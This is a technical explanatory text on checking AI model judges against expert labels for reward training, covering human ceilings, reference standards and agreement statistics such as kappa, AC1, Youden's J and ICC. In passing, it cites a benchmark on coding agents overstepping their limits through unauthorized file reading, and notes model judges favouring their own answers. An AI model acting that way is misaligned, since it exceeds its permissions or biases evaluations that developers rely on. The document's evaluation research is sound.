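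The experts explained their choices. A dietitian rejected one answer because it would not help someone with diabetes and should have stressed the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist objected to an answer that told people what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often left out harms and inaccuracies like these and repeated details from the answer instead. Both GPT-4 and the experts cited clarity as a strength, but GPT-4 tended to rate the more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts wanted something short that a worried client could take in. They mostly agreed in favouring answers that referred the reader to a professional.

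Model judges newer than GPT-4 (2023) do much better, though not in every case. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, about the same as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57). The correlation for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B was 0.43. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two model judges agreed well with the average of two experts (weighted kappa of 0.63 to 0.72), while lay people barely agreed with each other.

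*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that leading models reached the level of agreement between physicians on some of five tasks, but no general-purpose model did so on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini matched the physicians' 74%, while Claude and GPT-5 reached only 28% to 30%. A developer who had checked Claude on a different task would not have expected this gap.

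### The human ceiling

The *human ceiling* is experts' agreement with each other on the same items. A judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without it. In the invented example, the judge agrees with the experts on 164 of the 200 medical answers, or 82%. If two physicians would agree on 95% of those answers, the judge is a poor substitute for a physician. If they would agree on 80%, it does about as well as a second physician.

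*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) measured how often experts agreed with each other and how often a judge based on GPT-5 agreed with them. It used 208 of the 220 tasks in a set covering 44 occupations, leaving out 12 that the judge could not grade reliably. Experts in each occupation saw the request and ranked several pieces of work without being told which came from a model and which from a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers counted two verdicts as full agreement if they were the same, half if only one was a tie, and none if they picked opposite winners. On this measure, the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 65.7% of the time. The 5-point gap between these figures is a fairer measure of the judge's weakness than the 34-point gap between the judge and perfect agreement.

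"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, because a judge can exceed it. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and five experts compared each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. This is less strange than it looks. Suppose one report in each pair really is better and each expert, independently, spots it 70% of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

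0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A judge that was always right would agree with any one expert 70% of the time. On these assumptions GPT-5.5 was close to perfect, but with only ten pairs the margin of error runs from 54% to 80%. If we apply the same arithmetic to *GDPval* and ignore ties, the experts were right about 82% of the time and the judge about 74%.

Estimates of how often experts are right, when based on how often they agree, assume that experts make mistakes independently. If they share a mistake, such as favoring an answer for its formatting, their agreement overstates how often they are right. The estimates also assume that one answer really is better, which is doubtful for matters of preference.

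Averaging several experts' labels removes some of their individual errors, so a judge will usually agree better with the average than two experts agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* warns against reading this as the judge outperforming the experts. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, the agreement between two physicians was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the final adjudicated labels was 0.86 and 0.90. Those labels drew on the physicians' own verdicts, which partly explains the higher figures. The fairest comparison is between the judge's agreement with the panel's decision and that of an expert from outside the panel.

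The ceiling also changes as a policy improves, because its answers become harder to rank. In *GDPval*, agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work the graders could easily tell from a professional's. A developer therefore needs to measure the ceiling again on current answers. The judge's shortfall was larger on work by capable OpenAI models, which the researchers link to models' known tendency to favour their own answers. Anyone training such a model with this judge would be using it where it was least reliable.

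An average can also hide large differences between experts. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Santos, Duarte and colleagues (2026) asked eight physicians to sort 30 invented patients into three levels of cardiovascular risk under European guidelines. They measured the physicians' agreement with a separate committee of three senior cardiologists using weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones. One physician scored 0.15, another scored 0.93, and all eight together scored 0.52. With 30 patients each score is rough, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. A developer who hired only the physician who scored 0.15 would have had nearly worthless labels and, without the committee, no way of knowing it.

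### Building a reference standard

Since developers can't identify the best physician in advance, they combine several people's labels into a *reference standard*, the verdict they check the judge against. If each expert is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. As with repeated runs of a judge, combining labels helps only to the extent that the errors are independent.

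Experts can lose their independence when they see each other's labels. In Narayanan's study, three experts rated news summaries in two rounds, and in the second they could see each other's earlier scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Some of them may have noticed real mistakes, and others may simply have moved towards their colleagues' scores, but we can't tell which from the higher figure. If experts record their own labels before any discussion, a developer can at least see what changed.

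Seeing the judge's score could have the same effect. To prevent this, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, revealed information in stages. They were checking a judge that graded models' answers to business-school cases against a rubric. Three people with experience of grading such cases went through seven steps:

1. Decide whether the question and the instructor's solution are usable.
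2. Write a rubric of their own.
3. Read the model's answer for the first time and grade it against that rubric.
4. Look at the automated rubric and say whether it is acceptable.
5. Look at the judge's score and reasoning, and say whether the score is acceptable.
6. Compare the two rubrics.
7. Compare the two scores and say which is better.

All three graders scored the same ten answers. The judge's score was within ten percentage points of a human's in 40% of cases, while two humans' scores were that close in 46.7%. The judge was also 6.4 points more lenient on average. But after the graders saw the judge's scores and reasoning, they rated 96% of the scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they rated the judge's score as equal to or better than their own. A study that only asked graders to review the judge's scores would have reported only this approval. The graders may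 have been persuaded by good reasoning, or may have thought that quite different scores were defensible, but approval of a score they had seen is much weaker evidence than a matching score given without seeing it.

Experts should also not know who wrote an answer, because that may influence their grades. Removing names isn't always enough. Patwardhan and colleagues took model names out of the filenames, but OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Rewriting every answer in one style would hide these clues to authorship, but it might also change the quality the experts are meant to assess.

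When the independent labels differ, the developer can take the majority label or have the experts resolve the disagreement by discussion, which is called adjudication. The cardiologists in the study by Santos and colleagues classified the 30 patients separately, then discussed and resolved the 3 cases on which they disagreed. A vote is quicker, but discussion lets the one person who noticed a dangerous omission convince the others. The experts may also defer to a senior colleague whose argument is no better, which is another reason to keep the original labels.

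The choice of experts also affects the result. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two separate groups of physicians make the same 82,500 rubric decisions about Chinese medical answers. Most of the first group were residents, still in specialist training, and most of the second were fully qualified. Comparing the judge with each group separately shows whether its agreement depends on which experts the developer hired.

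### When there is more than one defensible answer

Adjudication makes sense when experts disagree because at least one has made a mistake, but it may not when they want different things from an answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental health prompts on eight factors. All three had the same instructions and a rubric, but their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually regard as the minimum. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage.

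Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so the disagreement wasn't random. Interviews showed three approaches, which gave most weight to safety, to keeping the person engaged, and to the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement would not remove such differences and that averaging conceals them. If three psychiatrists give an answer 1, 3 and 5, the average is the same as if all three had given it a 3, so a judge that gives it a 3 seems equally accurate in both cases.

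Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, and people can give coherent reasons for careless ratings. But the ratings followed a pattern, so it seems sensible to keep the spread of labels as well as the average. In the business-case study, human scores for one answer ranged from 0 to 100%, so a single "correct" score would have misrepresented them.

Developers who keep the spread of expert ratings still need a number for training, but they can decide what it represents. If two answers differ only on a point that experts dispute, the developer can give them the same reward so that GRPO favours neither. The developer can also deliberately adopt one school's approach, perhaps safety first for questions about suicide, and have experts check whether the judge follows it. Averaging the ratings is also a choice, and may produce a policy that none of the psychiatrists would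 endorse.

### When the experts are wrong

Even unanimous experts can be mistaken. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that compared clinicians' predictions of suicide risk with what happened to the patients, and found the predictions only slightly better than chance. Measuring agreement between clinicians could not have revealed this. Jafari and colleagues also cite the field trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, where agreement between clinicians ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the condition. Those clinicians assessed patients in person, and a grader who sees only a paragraph of text has less information.

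Some expert errors are oversights. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o, judging medical answers, flagged inaccuracies that human reviewers had missed, including drugs that didn't belong in an answer about asthma. They also describe VeriFact, which checks claims in hospital records. It agreed with the clinicians' reference labels on 89% to 93% of claims, while the clinicians agreed with each other on 67% to 89%. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, for the reason given above, but probably not every disagreement with the reference labels was VeriFact's mistake. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours annotating the 13,290 claims, and people doing that much repetitive checking will miss things.

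Older studies often counted every disagreement with the expert as the model's error. Tseng and colleagues reported that 2024 models fell about a third short of expert labels in finance, biomedicine and law. The models' own errors probably caused most of that gap, given how weak those models were, but any expert mistakes would also have counted against them, which matters more as model judges improve.

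Models now match experts on many tasks. In *GDPval*, experts rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, as good as or better than a professional's. In the cardiovascular study, the results table shows that eight of eleven models equalled or beat the physicians' pooled score, though the text says five. Expert labels are still useful, because people can often recognize better work than they could produce, especially with an hour to examine it. But an expert may well mark down an answer that is better because it relies on a finding the expert hasn't heard of.

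A developer could ask a second panel to review the 36 answers on which the invented judge and the experts disagree, but the panel also needs a random sample of the other 164, without knowing which answers were in dispute. Reviewing only the 36 can only raise the judge's measured agreement, because every label the panel changes moves towards the judge. It would also miss any mistakes that the judge and the experts share.

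Some questions have a better standard than an expert's opinion. If a policy writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the rules. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that takes much less work than grading the proof. A written norm can sometimes be turned into a program too. Santos and colleagues took the patient details that the models had extracted and entered them in a spreadsheet containing the official risk formula. When the models chose the risk category themselves, their agreement with the cardiologists was between 0.15 and 0.61 for the 20 patients to whom the formula applied. With the spreadsheet, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model.

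Another option is to wait for the outcome, such as whether a forecast comes true or a patient recovers. Outcomes can expose an error that a whole profession shares, but they arrive too late for most training runs and are missing for advice that nobody followed. One outcome is also weak evidence about one answer, because good advice can precede a bad result. Neither an outcome nor a program can determine how much detail a frightened patient wants, which the developer can only learn by asking patients.

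## How agreement between judge and experts is measured

Once a developer has chosen a reference standard, the simplest comparison is to count matching verdicts. In the invented example, the judge and the experts agreed on 164 of the 200 medical answers, a raw agreement of 0.82. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a similar median of 0.83 across 13 studies that measured raw agreement between judges and experts, with a range from 0.66 to 0.96.

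Some of the agreement between the judge and the experts is due to chance, and counting how often they agree doesn't distinguish between passing a bad answer and failing a good one. Other statistics address these problems, but they can give very different impressions of the same judge.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that neither the judge nor the experts read the answers, and each passed a random selection at their usual rate. The judge passes 66% of answers and the experts pass 60%. They would both pass 0.66 × 0.60 = 0.396 of the answers and both fail 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.136, so they would agree on 0.532 of them by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they actually cover:

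κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.82 − 0.532) ÷ (1 − 0.532) = 0.615

Many papers describe kappa in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale 0.615 is "substantial", but one more false pass would lower it to "moderate". These labels add little to the number because the boundaries between them are arbitrary, as Landis and Koch acknowledged, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

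Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different estimate of chance agreement. It uses the average of the two pass rates, here p = 0.63:

chance agreement = 2p(1 − p) = 0.466

AC1 = (0.82 − 0.466) ÷ (1 − 0.466) = 0.66

AC1 and kappa are close here because neither pass rate is far from half. If both raters pass nearly everything, kappa's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1, while AC1's approaches 0. Kappa's estimate is high because two raters who each pass 95% of answers would agree on most of them even without reading them. AC1 counts only guesses as chance, since the raters may pass 95% because 95% of the answers are good.

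### False passes and false failures

Kappa and AC1 treat the judge and the experts as two raters of equal standing. If the expert labels are the standard, it is more useful to look separately at the answers the experts passed and those they failed. The judge passed 108 of the 120 good answers, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It failed 56 of the 80 bad ones, so its specificity is 0.70. Youden's J combines the two:

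J = 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60

The judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so J, the difference between those rates, is 0.60. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy is 0.80 here, and it always ranks judges in the same order as J.

The judge's pass rate of 66% is 6 percentage points too high because its 24 false passes outnumber its 12 false failures. If it had made 18 errors of each kind, the pass rate would have been correct, and raw agreement would still have been 0.82. A correct pass rate therefore does not show that the individual verdicts are correct.

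Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show how J connects the judge's pass rate with the true one:

judge's pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × true failure rate

In the example this gives 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.66. If the policy improves until the experts would pass 70% of its answers, the judge's pass rate rises only to 72%. A true gain of 10 points is measured as 6 because the judge's scoring multiplies every difference in the true pass rate by J, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. A developer can also solve the equation for the true pass rate, a method called the Rogan–Gladen correction.

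Another common summary is macro-F1. The F1 score for one verdict is twice the number of times the judge and the experts both gave it, divided by that same number plus all the disagreements. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts:

F1 for passes = 216 ÷ (216 + 36) = 0.857

F1 for failures = 112 ÷ (112 + 36) = 0.757

macro-F1 = 0.81

Macro-F1 improves on raw agreement because it weights failures and passes equally, even when failures are rarer. But the F1 score for each class still depends on how many good and bad answers the sample contains.

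Judges R and S from the earlier example have identical figures unless the developer calculates them separately for each group. On long answers, judge R's specificity is 0.70 and judge S's is 0.40.

### When nearly every answer passes

The choice of statistic matters most when one verdict is rare, as failures are when a policy is already good. For example, suppose a second judge and the experts grade another 200 answers. Both pass 180, only the judge passes 10, only the experts pass another 10, and no answer is failed by both.

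| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| Experts fail | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

Raw agreement is 0.90, higher than the first judge's. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05, which means the judge agrees with the experts no better than chance. For AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is 0.89, which indicates excellent agreement.

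This is the kappa paradox, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example in which three people sorted 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomized individuals or whole communities. Their raw agreement was 0.84, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues conclude that AC1 is always the appropriate choice. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that AC1 doesn't fix kappa, because AC1 uses a different model of chance and so measures something else.

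Kappa is the better measure here for a judge that has to find bad answers. The experts failed ten answers and the judge passed all ten, so its specificity is 0 and its J is also about −0.05. A judge that passed all 200 answers without reading them would have a raw agreement of 0.95 and an AC1 of 0.95, both higher than the second judge's, but its kappa and J would be 0. Ten bad answers are limited evidence, though, because a judge that usually catches a quarter of bad answers would miss ten in a row about 6% of the time.

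A low kappa doesn't always mean a poor judge. The middle column below shows the results the first judge would get, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on a batch of 200 answers of which the experts failed only 10.

| | First judge, 80 bad answers | First judge, 10 bad answers | Second judge, 10 bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement (kappa) | 0.532 | 0.833 | 0.905 |
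| Cohen's kappa | 0.615 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

The first judge is no worse in the middle column than in the left one, but its kappa has nearly halved. Comparing kappas from samples with different failure rates is therefore misleading. Raw agreement and AC1 barely differ between the middle and right columns, although the first judge catches seven of the ten bad answers and the second catches none.

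*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts and 0.24 when the concepts had been altered. We can't tell how much of the drop came from harder items and how much from a different mix of verdicts without sensitivity and specificity.

Researchers sometimes blame the paradox for low kappas that it can't fully explain. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash agreed well with people about unauthorized file reading (kappa 0.85). For two rare kinds of violation its kappa was −0.01 and −0.02, which the paper attributes mainly to their rarity. But rarity can only shrink a positive kappa, not make it negative, because kappa is negative only when J is too. On those items, the judge picked out violations no better than guessing would, perhaps because there were too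 few violations to show any skill it had.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sensibly reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together. In some of its samples, one annotator gave every item the same verdict, which makes kappa exactly zero. AC1 remained high, which is right for a measure of how often the annotators agreed, but that annotator's verdicts provide no evidence about which items are bad.

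Collot and colleagues argue for choosing judges by J or balanced accuracy. They describe two judges that checked 1,000 labelled answers, 83 of which were safety violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless answers. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B scores higher on raw agreement (0.90 against 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but A scores higher on J (0.61 against 0.49).

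Their argument is convincing if the aim is to measure how often models misbehave, since J is then the factor by which the judge shrinks real differences. It doesn't justify preferring A for every purpose, because with so few violations J gives one missed violation the same weight as 11 false alarms, and a developer may want a different ratio. Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures consistency between raters when the goal is accuracy against the truth, but this holds only as far as the expert labels are correct.

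A developer who has too few bad answers can label more of those that the judge failed. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, where two physicians checked a panel of judges on 640 answers to questions about eyes. The panel had passed the great majority of all answers, but only about half of those in the sample. Sampling this way gives a steadier estimate of how the judge handles errors, but it also changes the statistics. If the developer in the running example labelled 100 answers that the judge had passed and 100 that it had failed, sensitivity and specificity would both be about 0.82, instead of 0.90 and 0.70. Weighting the answers back to their original proportions corrects this.

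### Graded scores

A judge scoring from 1 to 10 will seldom match the expert's score exactly, so counting identical scores is too strict. Suppose an expert gives five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. One judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, always three points too low. Another gives them 5, 4, 7, 6 and 8, which is off by one point on four answers but matches the expert's average.

The mean signed difference is the average of the judge's score minus the expert's, so it measures how lenient or harsh the judge is. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Correlation (usually Pearson's) measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the expert's. Adding a constant to every score or compressing the scale doesn't change the correlation. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) replaces each score with its rank and ignores the distances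 between scores.

Weighted kappa penalizes large errors more than small ones, usually by the square of the difference:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference if scores were paired at random)

The first judge's score is always three points away from the expert's, so the average squared difference is 9. Pairing the scores at random would give an average of 13, so weighted kappa is 1 − 9/13 = 0.31.

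Krippendorff's alpha has almost the same form, but it estimates chance agreement from all the raters' scores pooled together. It works for any number of raters and any type of score, even when some scores are missing, so a developer can use it when each expert labelled a different part of the calibration set.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. The absolute-agreement version for single scores is:

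ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between raters + error variance)

For the first judge this is 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 4.5 + 0) = 0.36, where the 4.5 comes entirely from its harshness. The consistency version leaves out the variance between raters and gives 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC larger than the absolute-agreement ICC shows a systematic bias. Both, in turn, have separate versions for single raters and for averages, and Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that an ICC is impossible to interpret unless the paper says which version it used.

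| | Judge that is always 3 points low | Judge that is off by 1 either way |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed difference | −3.0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The second judge is better for average scores or a pass mark, but the first is better for GRPO, which ignores a constant offset. The developer would have rejected the first judge based on its alpha of 0.05.

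The same conflict appears with real marks. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (November 2026) had seven models mark data science projects by 56 students and compared their marks with those of the teaching assistants on 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total. The table shows five of the seven judges.

| Judge | Correlation | Mean signed difference | Mean absolute error |
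|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | −41.2 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | −21.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | −10.2 | 13.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | −48.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | −6.3 | 14.0 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation of the seven but marked the projects an average of 41 points lower than the teaching assistants did. Its mean absolute error is almost the same size as its mean signed difference, so it must have marked nearly every project too low. Haiku 4.5, which marked only 50 of the projects, had the smallest bias and the lowest correlation. Its errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out, so its average was nearly right even though many individual marks were wrong.

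A developer who chose by bias alone would pick Haiku 4.5, which is probably the worst of these judges to train against. All the projects answered the same assignment, so the correlation is a fair guide to how well each judge would rank the answers in a GRPO group. The gap between Opus 5.5 and the next few judges means little, because with 56 projects a correlation of 0.74 has an uncertainty range of about 0.59 to 0.84. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked the projects nearly as well as Opus 5.5, with a quarter of the bias.

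The teaching assistants may also have been generous, since they were marking students who were still learning. And agreement with the assistants doesn't show that a judge notices mistakes. When Alexander replaced the main finding of a model-written project with a wrong one, the average mark from Opus 5.5 stayed at 82%.

A judge can also be weak even when its average error is small. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with twelve graduate students on 150 items from six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' average score for a chatbot answer from MT-Bench typically differed from the students' average by 8.5% of the scale. The error was larger, at 13%, for items from ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic statements. Yet the ICC was lower on MT-Bench, at 0.52, than on ToxiGen, at 0.86. The same error lowers the ICC more when answers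 are close in quality, as on MT-Bench, than when items range from harmless to vicious, as on ToxiGen.

Weighted kappa and correlation are poor measures of agreement when scores barely vary. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, two annotators gave nearly every item a 4 or 5 out of 5. Weighted kappa was low despite their close agreement, for the same reason as in the pass-or-fail case. On one criterion both annotators gave every item a 5, so correlation was undefined. The paper relies on AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scores. AC2 confirms that the annotators agreed, but scores used as a reward also need to vary between items.

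Li and colleagues mainly tested whether the range of the scale matters. Every person and every model scored the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The ICC between the people's average scores and the models' was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The common 1-to-10 format may be a poor default, although the differences are small and the best scale depended on the task, with 0–10 doing best on MT-Bench.

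Their overall figures are also higher than a developer with one judge should expect, because they come from comparing the average of six models with the average of twelve people. Alone, GPT-4o reached 0.82 on the 0–5 scale and the small model Mistral 7B reached 0.60. Pooling the benchmarks also raised the ICC. It was below 0.6 on three of the six benchmarks but 0.853 when they were pooled, because toxic statements and chatbot answers get such different scores.

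### Agreement on averages and on single answers

The same effect is stronger when researchers average each model's scores before comparing them. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a judge called ProofAutoGrader from Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark olympiad proofs out of 7. It receives each proof with a reference solution and marking guidelines. Human experts and ProofAutoGrader both marked proofs by 14 public models on 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. The correlation between their average marks per model was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal systems, it was 0.87.

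These figures give little evidence of how accurately the judge scores a single proof. If its random error on one proof has a standard deviation of 2 points, its error on an average of 30 proofs has a standard deviation of 2 ÷ √30 = 0.37. The experts' averages on the basic problems ranged from 0.8 to 6.2 points, so an error of that size would hardly change the ranking. The correlation may be lower among the internal systems because they all came from one project and may differ less from each other.

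Luong and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 proofs that human experts had marked. The models had to sort each proof into one of four categories of about equal size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54% of the time. Unlike ProofAutoGrader, these models had neither a reference solution nor guidelines, so the results are not directly comparable. The researchers also found that ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed major logical errors and gave low marks to correct but unconventional proofs, and they recommend using it alongside human marking when individual results matter.

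A developer who wants to know which of two models is better can compare their average scores, as long as the judge doesn't favour one of the models. When the scores are used as a reward, the judge has to agree with the experts on single answers, and in GRPO specifically on the differences between answers to the same question.

A judge's scores can correlate highly with an expert's over single answers even if the judge ranks answers to the same question wrongly. Suppose an expert scores two answers to an easy question 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard question 3 and 2. The judge scores the same answers 8 and 9, and 2 and 3. The correlation over the four answers is 0.95 because both give the easy question's answers higher scores. But the judge scores the worse answer higher on both questions, so training would push the policy toward the worse answer each time.

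Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores released with the answers. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which is also the first step in GRPO, lowered the correlation to 0.27. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores came from differences between prompts, which GRPO discards.

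Landesberg then used the scores to pick the best of the four answers. These picks achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect picks would have brought over random ones. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, the share rose to 61%, though 500 of the pairs were easy ones that raised the result. Landesberg tested selection rather than training, so the exact loss in GRPO may be different.

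A developer can run the same check by having experts label several answers to each question and calculating the correlation within questions. A calibration set with only one answer per question doesn't allow this calculation, however large it is.

### One expert or the average of several

As the previous section explained, a judge usually agrees better with a panel's average than two experts agree with each other. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every score is the true quality plus independent random error. The expected correlation between a judge and the average of k experts is:

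r = V ÷ √((V + Eⱼ)(V + Eₑ ÷ k))

V is the variance of true quality, Eⱼ is the judge's error variance and Eₑ is one expert's error variance. If all three are equal, two experts correlate at 0.50, and so do the judge and any one expert. The judge's correlation rises to 0.61 with the average of three experts and 0.68 with the average of twelve, because averaging partly cancels out the experts' errors. Even a judge with 50% more error variance than an expert correlates at 0.55 with the average of three, which exceeds the human ceiling of 0.50 although the judge is less accurate than any of the experts.

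The opposite mistake is to compare an expert with an average that includes that expert's own score. In this model, one expert of three correlates at 0.82 with the average of all three and at only 0.58 with the average of the other two. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 sets of human labels and estimated an upper bound from the agreement between single raters and the combined ratings. If the combined ratings include the rater's own score, a judge as good as a human would still fall short of the bound. Including that score can't explain all the shortfalls they found; for example, on one set of pass-or-fail judgments about conversations, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.05 and the bound was 0.58.

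Comparing the judge with each expert separately avoids both problems. Bulla and colleagues did this in their ophthalmology study, where a senior ophthalmologist and a resident rated the same answers.

| Cohen's kappa | Factual accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and ophthalmologist | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Judges and resident | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Ophthalmologist and resident | 0.66 | 0.57 |

On accuracy, the judges agreed with each physician better than the physicians agreed with each other. Two features of the setup may explain this. The judges' verdict was a vote among up to three models, and the models compared each answer with a reference answer that the same ophthalmologist had written, so that ophthalmologist's opinion in effect informed the verdict. Averaging the experts' ratings can't be the reason, since nobody averaged them. On completeness, the judges had the same help but agreed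 with a physician less well than a second physician did.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, built a test that uses both kinds of comparison. Three annotators scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with reference answers, and 54 models did the same. In the first step, a judge's scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, and 36 of the 54 passed. Correlation ignores leniency, so the second step calculates the judge's kappa with each annotator separately and compares the average with the annotators' kappas with each other:

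z = (judge's average kappa − annotators' average kappa) ÷ standard deviation of the annotators' kappas

A judge with a z between −1 and 1 counts as human-like, and 23 judges met this condition. Another four scored above 1, which Han and colleagues call super-consistent. They say this could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of the answers. The other nine judges that had passed the first step failed the second.

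Using correlation first and kappa second is a sound way to catch judges that rank answers well but score them too harshly. The cut-off is less sound because it depends on a standard deviation calculated from only three pairs of annotators. The published results imply that this standard deviation was about 0.02 to 0.03, so tiny differences in kappa decide which judges pass. They also imply an average kappa between annotators of about 0.78, although the paper gives 0.801. If the annotators had been less consistent with each other, the average would have been lower and the standard deviation probably larger, so worse judges would have passed. The task was also fairly easy for a judge, because the judge always had a correct answer to refer to.

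### Choosing a statistic

Geijer and colleagues advise reporting at least two measures of agreement because no single measure is adequate. For a judge that sets a reward, the most useful measures are sensitivity and specificity for pass-or-fail verdicts, and within-question correlation for graded scores. The figures in brackets are for the 200 medical answers.

| Question | Statistic | What it can hide |
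|---|---|---|
| How often do the judge and the experts give the same verdict? | Raw agreement (0.82) | Missed failures, when failures are rare |
| Do they agree more than random verdicts at their usual rates would? | Cohen's kappa (0.615) | A good judge, when failures are rare |
| Do they agree more than chance, if a high pass rate isn't itself a sign of guessing? | AC1 (0.66) | A judge that passes everything |
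| How well does the judge recognize good answers, and bad ones? | Sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.70) | Errors that depend on a feature, unless calculated within groups |
| How much does a verdict reveal about quality? | Youden's J (0.60) | Which of the two errors is more common |
| How well do the judge's passes and failures match the experts', with equal weight for each? | Macro-F1 (0.81) | Effects of the mix of good and bad answers |
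| Is the judge lenient or harsh overall? | Difference in pass rates (+6 points) or mean signed difference | Errors in opposite directions |
| How far off is a typical score? | Mean absolute error | A failure to separate answers of similar quality |
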